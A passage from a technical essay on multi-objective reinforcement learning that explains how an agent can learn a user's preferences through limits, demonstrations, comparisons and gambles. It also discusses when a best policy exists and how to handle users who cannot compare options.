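The limits rule out trip A without any comparisons, but they don't settle the choice between B and C. The agent chooses B if it adds the scores and C if it maximises the lower score. After giving four numbers, the user would need to make only one comparison, between B and C.

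Limits and comparisons therefore work well together. Hard limits keep the agent from wasting questions on outcomes the user would reject, and comparisons show how the user trades off the remaining outcomes. Zeng's algorithm instead derives limits from the user's choices, and in one run no policy met them. Users who set limits before they know what is possible could easily cause the same problem. An agent that also had their priority order could relax the least important limit first, instead of relaxing them all.

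A limit also has to specify whether it applies to the average result or to every pull. Constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises one reward subject to a constraint on another, often places the constraint on an average. In the five-option example, a user who needs 0.7 in the first objective can get 0.3 in the second if the limit applies to the average, because the agent can mix the two extremes. If the limit applies to every pull and each option always gives the same result, a quarter of the pulls in that mixture break it. The agent must then take (0.9, 0.1) every time, and gets only 0.1 in the second objective.

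Neither version suits the commuter who needs to be on time for at least 75% of trips, because that limit applies to how often trips succeed. A passenger who says "no more than 30 minutes" could mean any of the three limits, so the agent should ask which one before it trains a policy.

### Learning from demonstrations

Users who find it hard to describe what they want can sometimes demonstrate it. Lu (2025), a doctoral thesis on multi-objective reinforcement learning for uses such as energy management, presents an algorithm for users whose preferences are unknown or hard to elicit. The algorithm, dynamic-weight preference inference (DWPI), infers a vector of preference weights from demonstrations, so the agent doesn't have to ask any questions.

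When a weighted sum does describe the user, one demonstration can reveal a lot. On the convex map of Deep Sea Treasure, suppose the user steers to a treasure worth 16.1, which takes nine steps. They could have had 15.1 in eight steps or 19.6 in 13. Let p be the amount of treasure the user would give up to save a step. If they chose well, then

16.1 − 9p ≥ 15.1 − 8p, so p ≤ 1

16.1 − 9p ≥ 19.6 − 13p, so p ≥ 0.875

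The other seven routes don't narrow the range further. A single trip has shown that a step is worth between 0.875 and 1 unit of treasure to this user. It narrows the range this far because a favourite route beats nine alternatives at once, whereas an ordinary comparison covers one pair.

Suppose a user on the original map steers to the treasure worth 50. No weights make this the best route. If the weight on treasure is above about 0.128, the treasure worth 124 scores highest, and if it is below, the treasure worth 1 does. An algorithm that has to return a vector of weights will pick one anyway, and an agent that acts on it will go to one end of the map or the other, even though the demonstration showed which treasure the user wanted.

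The agent could keep this information by recording that the user prefers the demonstrated outcome to each of the other nine and giving those comparisons to a Gaussian process. It would need to know what the alternatives were, for example from a coverage set it had already learned. It would also have to treat the nine comparisons as related, because a user who chose the wrong route would make several of them wrong at once.

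Demonstrations also depend on the user's skill. If a user takes 16 steps to reach the treasure worth 50, the agent can tell that two of them were mistakes, because no monotone function prefers a longer route to the same treasure. A jerky drive is harder to interpret, because the driver may not care about comfort or may be bad at braking. And many users, such as a patient choosing a treatment, can't demonstrate what they want at all.

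In random environments, an agent can learn more from the user's separate decisions than from the final result. Suppose the cook from the gathering task has five steps left and leaves the river after catching two fish, but on another day, also with five steps left, stays after catching none. With a weighted sum, the fish already caught can't affect whether the cook should leave. If neither decision was a mistake or a choice between equally good options, the two decisions together rule out every set of weights. An agent could look for such pairs in its demonstrations before it decides to represent the user's preferences with weights.

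## What can the user's answers never reveal?

An agent can learn from comparisons between guaranteed outcomes which ones the user prefers, but not by how much. Under SER, where u applies to a policy's average result, this ranking is all the agent needs. Under ESR, the agent also needs to know the user's attitude to risk, which it can't learn from any number of these comparisons. Some users may even have preferences that can't be represented by assigning each outcome a single number.

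### Same order, different gambles

Suppose one user has u = xy and another has u = √(xy). They rank all non-negative outcomes in the same order, because taking square roots never changes which of two numbers is larger. Now suppose each user can choose between (0.4, 0.4) for sure and a coin flip between (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 0).

| | u = xy | u = √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) for sure | 0.16 | 0.4 |
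| Coin flip under ESR | 0.245 | 0.35 |
| Coin flip under SER | 0.1225 | 0.35 |

Under SER, both users should take the sure outcome, because the flip averages only (0.35, 0.35). Under ESR, the first user should take the flip and the second should not. An agent that has only seen a user's choices between sure outcomes can't tell which of the two it is working for.

Economists call information about order ordinal, and information about the relative size of differences cardinal. Any strictly increasing transformation of u keeps the order, but only transformations of the form au + b, with a > 0, also keep every choice between gambles.

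*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a similar example with one objective. A safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. If the win is 11, the risky action is better on average, and if it is 9, the safe one is. But in both cases a person who compares single results ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so even infinitely many error-free comparisons would not show which action is better.

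The problem disappears in a deterministic environment like Deep Sea Treasure, where the agent can simply pick the outcome the user ranks highest.

### Asking about gambles

To learn the cardinal part, the agent can set the utility of (0, 0) to 0 and that of (0.7, 0.7) to 1. It then asks the user to choose between (0.4, 0.4) for sure and a gamble that gives (0.7, 0.7) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. The value of p at which the user is indifferent is the utility of (0.4, 0.4). This value is 0.33 for the user with u = xy and 0.57 for the user with u = √(xy). If the user makes no mistakes, seven questions are enough to narrow it to a range of less than 0.01.

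The agent doesn't have to ask about gambles for every outcome. If it already knows how the users rank the outcomes, it knows that both like (0.9, 0.1) as much as (0.3, 0.3). Gambles between outcomes that score equally on both objectives, such as (0.3, 0.3), therefore determine the utility of all the others. The Gaussian process method needs only a small change to the probit formula, where the average utility of the gamble replaces the utility of a single outcome. The rest of the method still works because an average of jointly normal quantities is also normal.

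The user has to see the probability of each result, not just the averages. Hayes and colleagues, in their paper on ESR dominance, describe a town that will build only one power facility and so can't average over many attempts. They also compare two options. The first yields (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal probability. The second yields (0, 2) with probability 0.9 and (5, 2) with probability 0.1. The averages are (0, 2) and (0.5, 2), so anyone who sees only those will choose the second option. But a user who gets no value from a result below 10 in the first objective should choose the first option, which exceeds 10 half the time.

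Showing the user past episodes isn't a reliable substitute, because someone who watches a risky trip end well might approve of the result or disapprove of the decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge decisions. If so, and the win is 11, they would prefer the risky action to the safe one even after seeing it lose. The paper proves that such comparisons identify the best policy. However, this requires people to know the odds and recognise a good decision, which a passenger who wanted the car to work out the best route may be unable to do.

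### Can the agent learn from mistakes instead?

The probit model seems to offer a way to avoid gambles. It ties the user's mistakes to differences in utility, so the agent could work out the size of a difference from how often the user's answers vary.

Theory supports this idea if the model of mistakes is exactly right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies the Boltzmann model, which is like the probit model but uses a logistic curve. The paper shows that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than error-free ones, because the error rates depend on how much better one option is than the other. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that when people can see everything relevant, comparisons under this model completely determine the optimal policy.

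But error rates measure how easily a user can tell two outcomes apart, which need not match how they feel about risk. Suppose a user would choose between gambles according to xy, but makes mistakes according to √(xy), with σ = 0.2. They prefer (0.4, 0.4) to (0, 0) in 92% of their answers, and (0.7, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.4) in 86%. The agent infers that the step from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.4) is larger, so it turns down the coin flip, which the user wanted. More data of the same kind would only strengthen that inference.

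The agent would also have to ask each question about 180 times to tell 92% from 86% with reasonable confidence, and a user who remembered earlier answers would not give 180 independent ones. A user who never made mistakes would give the agent no cardinal information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* warns that its result relies heavily on infinite data and the precise form of the noise.

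A Gaussian process returns a number for every outcome, but when the user has compared only guaranteed outcomes, the spacing between those numbers comes partly from the kernel and the assumed noise. Under SER, this does little harm as long as the order is right, but under ESR it can change which policy is best.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) finds the same gap in the training of language models. When a new version of a model answers some prompts better and others worse, people's comparisons show which answer is better for each prompt, but not whether the gains outweigh the losses. The paper proves that no fine-tuning algorithm that uses only ordinal feedback can always select the version people like best. In its experiments, performance on some prompts fell steadily throughout training, so standard methods were already making these trade-offs without the information needed to make them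 well.

### Does a best policy exist?

Even if an agent knows u exactly, there may be no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto studies when one exists in problems with finitely many states and actions.

Under SER, a best policy exists for any starting state as long as u is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. This policy can choose its actions from the current state alone, though it may have to randomise. The proof uses the set of all average return vectors that policies can achieve. This set forms a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. The shape is bounded and includes its own edges, so a continuous function always reaches a highest value on it.

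Monotonicity doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the agent makes one choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and

u(x, y) = x/2 + y + 1 if x > 0, and x/2 + y otherwise

This function rises whenever either objective does. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, its average is (p, 1 − p), which has value 2 − p/2 when p is above zero. A probability of 0.1 gives 1.95 and a probability of 0.01 gives 1.995, so a smaller positive p is always better. But at p = 0 the agent loses the bonus and the value drops to 1, so no policy is best.

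This matters little in practice, since an agent that stops at p = 0.01 loses only 0.005. Many thresholds also cause no difficulty. A passenger who needs a comfort score of at least 4 is satisfied at exactly 4, so the agent can aim for that. The difficulty arises when the user wants strictly more than 4 but otherwise prefers as little comfort as possible, for example because that makes the trip faster.

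Under ESR, there may be no best policy if an episode never ends. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. The user wants the largest possible total but is very unhappy if either objective stays at zero. The agent should therefore take (1, 0) once, as late as it can. Doing so on the first step gives a utility of about 112, on the second about 1,011 and on the third about 1,101. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever, the first objective stays at zero.

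This can't happen in an episode of fixed maximum length with finitely many possible rewards, because there are only finitely many deterministic ways to respond to what has happened so far. One of them must be best, and randomising can't improve on it under ESR. This holds for every u, including functions with sharp thresholds.

Rodriguez-Soto also states that, for continuous functions under ESR, some best policy needs only the current state, provided that such policies can produce every return other policies can. The two-step problem from earlier contradicts this. With u = xy, an agent that looks only at the current state scores half as much as one that remembers its first reward, although it can produce all the same returns. The proof compares only policies without memory, so the policy it finds is only the best of those. For a continuous u, a best policy exists, but it may have to depend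 on the time and the accrued reward.

A stricter requirement is that one policy should be best from every state at once. Under SER, Rodriguez-Soto proves that such a policy exists if u is a strictly increasing transformation of a weighted sum, with or without an added constant. Under ESR, the proof covers only the weighted sum itself. A smooth, strictly monotone function isn't enough in either case. For example, suppose u = x² + y², and the agent receives (1, 0) before choosing between (0, 6) and (4, 4):

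| | Chooses (0, 6) | Chooses (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from the start | 37 | 41 |
| Utility from the second state alone | 36 | 32 |

Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it looks best from the start but not from a state it later reaches. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user still counts rewards already received. If the first reward still counts, the agent should choose (4, 4), and including the accrued reward in its state removes the contradiction. If the user judges only future rewards, the agent should choose (0, 6), even though it planned otherwise.

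### Which preferences fit a function?

Instead of starting with u, Rodriguez-Soto also starts with a user's preferences and asks whether some function would lead an agent to the same best policies. The theorem has three conditions:

- The user can compare any two options, if only to say that they are equally good.
- The preferences never go round in a circle.
- From every state under consideration, the user likes at least one available policy at least as much as all the others.

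Under SER, these conditions are enough for a suitable scalarisation function to exist. The proof takes the user's favourite outcome from each state, ranks these favourites and gives them the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every other outcome gets 0. An agent that maximises this function picks a favourite from every state. A user with strict priorities can meet the conditions, even though no function can rank every outcome as that user does.

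An agent that is still learning can't use the function in the proof, because writing it down requires already knowing the user's favourites. The function also gives the same value to a near miss and a disaster. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable function exists, but not that the agent could find it or safely use an approximation.

Rodriguez-Soto states the same result for ESR, but there it fails. Suppose a parent has one ticket and two children, so the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The parent prefers a fair coin flip to giving the ticket to either child outright, and likes other odds less the further they are from even. These preferences meet all three conditions. But under ESR the flip is worth

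½u(1, 0) + ½u(0, 1)

which can't be higher than both u(1, 0) and u(0, 1). The proof assigns a value to each gamble separately, whereas under ESR the values of the outcomes determine the value of the gamble. Under SER there is no difficulty. The flip averages (0.5, 0.5), so the parent could have u = xy.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility rules out such cases with a condition called independence. If someone prefers A to B, they must also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. The parent is indifferent between the two children, so independence would require them to be indifferent between the coin flip and choosing either child outright. The agent can test this with a single question about the flip. If the parent prefers the flip to both certain outcomes, no choice of u will make ESR fit their preferences.

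### When the user cannot compare

The theorem's first condition may fail too. A patient might be unable to say whether a better chance of a cure is worth severe side effects, and still not think the two treatments are equally good.

A small improvement can help tell these cases apart. Suppose a passenger has no preference between trips that score (8, 3) and (5, 6) for speed and comfort. If the trips are equally good, raising the first to (8.1, 3) should make it the better one. If the passenger still can't choose, no strictly monotone u fits these answers, because both (8, 3) and (8.1, 3) would need the same utility as (5, 6). The passenger might not notice a difference of 0.1, so the agent should also try larger improvements.

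Drago and colleagues allow the answer "incomparable" for such users. They cite experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted. In another study, people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. These results are evidence that at least some hesitation reflects real conflict, and that forcing an answer can make the data worse.

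Several functions together can represent such a user, who clearly prefers an option only when all the functions rank it higher. Suppose a user is torn between (x + y)/2 and 6.25xy. Both functions rank (0.5, 0.5) above (0.4, 0.4), but only the second ranks (0.4, 0.4) above (0.9, 0.1), so the user has no clear preference between those two. An agent that models the user with a Gaussian process could easily mistake this indecision for its own uncertainty and keep asking, although there is no answer to find.

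### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues require a model of the user's answers to make sensible predictions in extreme cases. If one option is far better in every objective, the model should predict that the user will most likely prefer it. If the options are equal in every objective, the most likely answer should be "equally good". If each option is far better than the other in some objective, the most likely answer should be "incomparable".

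With two or more objectives, provably no model that meets these requirements has a loss that is convex in the utility difference. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual answer. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that moves downhill can't get stuck away from the minimum.

To see why this is impossible, let one option be better by x in the first objective and worse by x in the second. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer both when x is very large and when it is very negative, so its loss levels off at both ends. A convex curve can level off at both ends only if it is flat, so "incomparable" must be equally likely for every x. The proof then shows that the probabilities of the two clear preferences must also be constant. The probability of "equally good" is therefore constant too, but it has to be the most likely answer at x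 = 0 and not at either end, which is a contradiction.

Drago and colleagues' own model extends the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts a preference by applying a logistic curve to the difference in utility. Let δ be the vector of differences between the two options, with one entry per objective. Each answer gets a score:

- First option better: half the sum of the entries of δ
- Second option better: minus half that sum
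- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of the entries of δ) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the total for all four. Here α and β describe how readily the user calls options equal or incomparable, and γ describes how sensitive they are to conflict. With two objectives, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives these probabilities:

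| Difference δ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 2% |
| (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

The agent can use such answers to learn the reward vector rather than u, but even unlimited data don't fully determine it. The answers determine the sum of the objectives, but they determine the differences between the objectives only up to an unknown scale. With two objectives, the agent also can't tell which is which.

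With three objectives, the problem is worse. The differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers for both, even though one option is at least as good as the other in every objective in the first case and the objectives conflict in the second. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the model's predictions stay the same for every pair of options if the agent subtracts each reward from two thirds of the total and uses the result in its place.

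These ambiguities affect which policies the agent can trust. It can always find the policies that are best for an equally weighted sum. With two objectives, policies that are best for other positive weights on the learned rewards are also Pareto-optimal for the true ones, but they may cover only part of the Pareto front. With three objectives, Pareto-optimality is guaranteed only when the weights are nearly equal, and policies for other weights may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. Drago and colleagues say the guarantees become vacuous beyond three objectives. With four or more, the model also can't both meet all its basic requirements and always assign a higher probability to a clear preference than to "incomparable" when one option dominates the other.

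The lack of a convex loss adds a further error, which grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink as the agent collects more data. Drago and colleagues have an efficient procedure that avoids this error with two objectives, but finding one for three is an open problem. Their analysis also assumes that the number of objectives is known and that utility is a weighted sum of known features. The paper's only experiment is an illustration in a small grid world, so it doesn't show how people would use the fourth answer.

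### The agent still has to choose

The car has to follow some policy whether or not its passenger can compare the trips. Waiting at the kerb instead of choosing a trip is also a policy, and it has its own results.

Drago and colleagues mention the economist Amartya Sen's view that when preferences are incomplete, it is rational to choose any option that no other option beats. This rules out bad choices, but it can leave the whole Pareto front. The choice among the remaining options then has to be based on something other than the user's preferences.

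When a user is torn between two scalarisation functions, their answers can't show how to scale the functions before averaging them. For (x + y)/2 and 6.25xy, the average is 0.7 for (0.4, 0.4) and 0.53 for (0.9, 0.1), so the agent would choose the balanced option. Multiplying the first function by ten changes none of its rankings, even between gambles, but the averages become 2.5 and 2.78, and the agent would choose (0.9, 0.1). The designer would have to pick a scale, and that would determine which option the agent chooses.

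The agent shouldn't decide each case separately either. Suppose it has planned the trip that scores (8.1, 3). It switches to (5, 6), which the passenger can't compare with the first trip, and then to (8, 3), which the passenger can't compare with the second. The passenger has no objection to either switch but ends up with a trip that is clearly worse than the original.

An agent that sticks to one strictly monotone u avoids this, which is a good reason to use a scalarisation function even for a user who doesn't have one, as long as it agrees with all their clear preferences. But the designer then has to choose part of that function, and another designer could choose differently without contradicting anything the user has said.

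The agent can also show the user the remaining options and ask for a decision. A patient who can't rank two treatments may still have to pick one, and has more right to make that choice than an engineer does. The agent can act on the decision, but it may not reflect a preference the patient held before or would apply to other cases. The agent should record that it forced the choice and give that answer less weight when estimating u.
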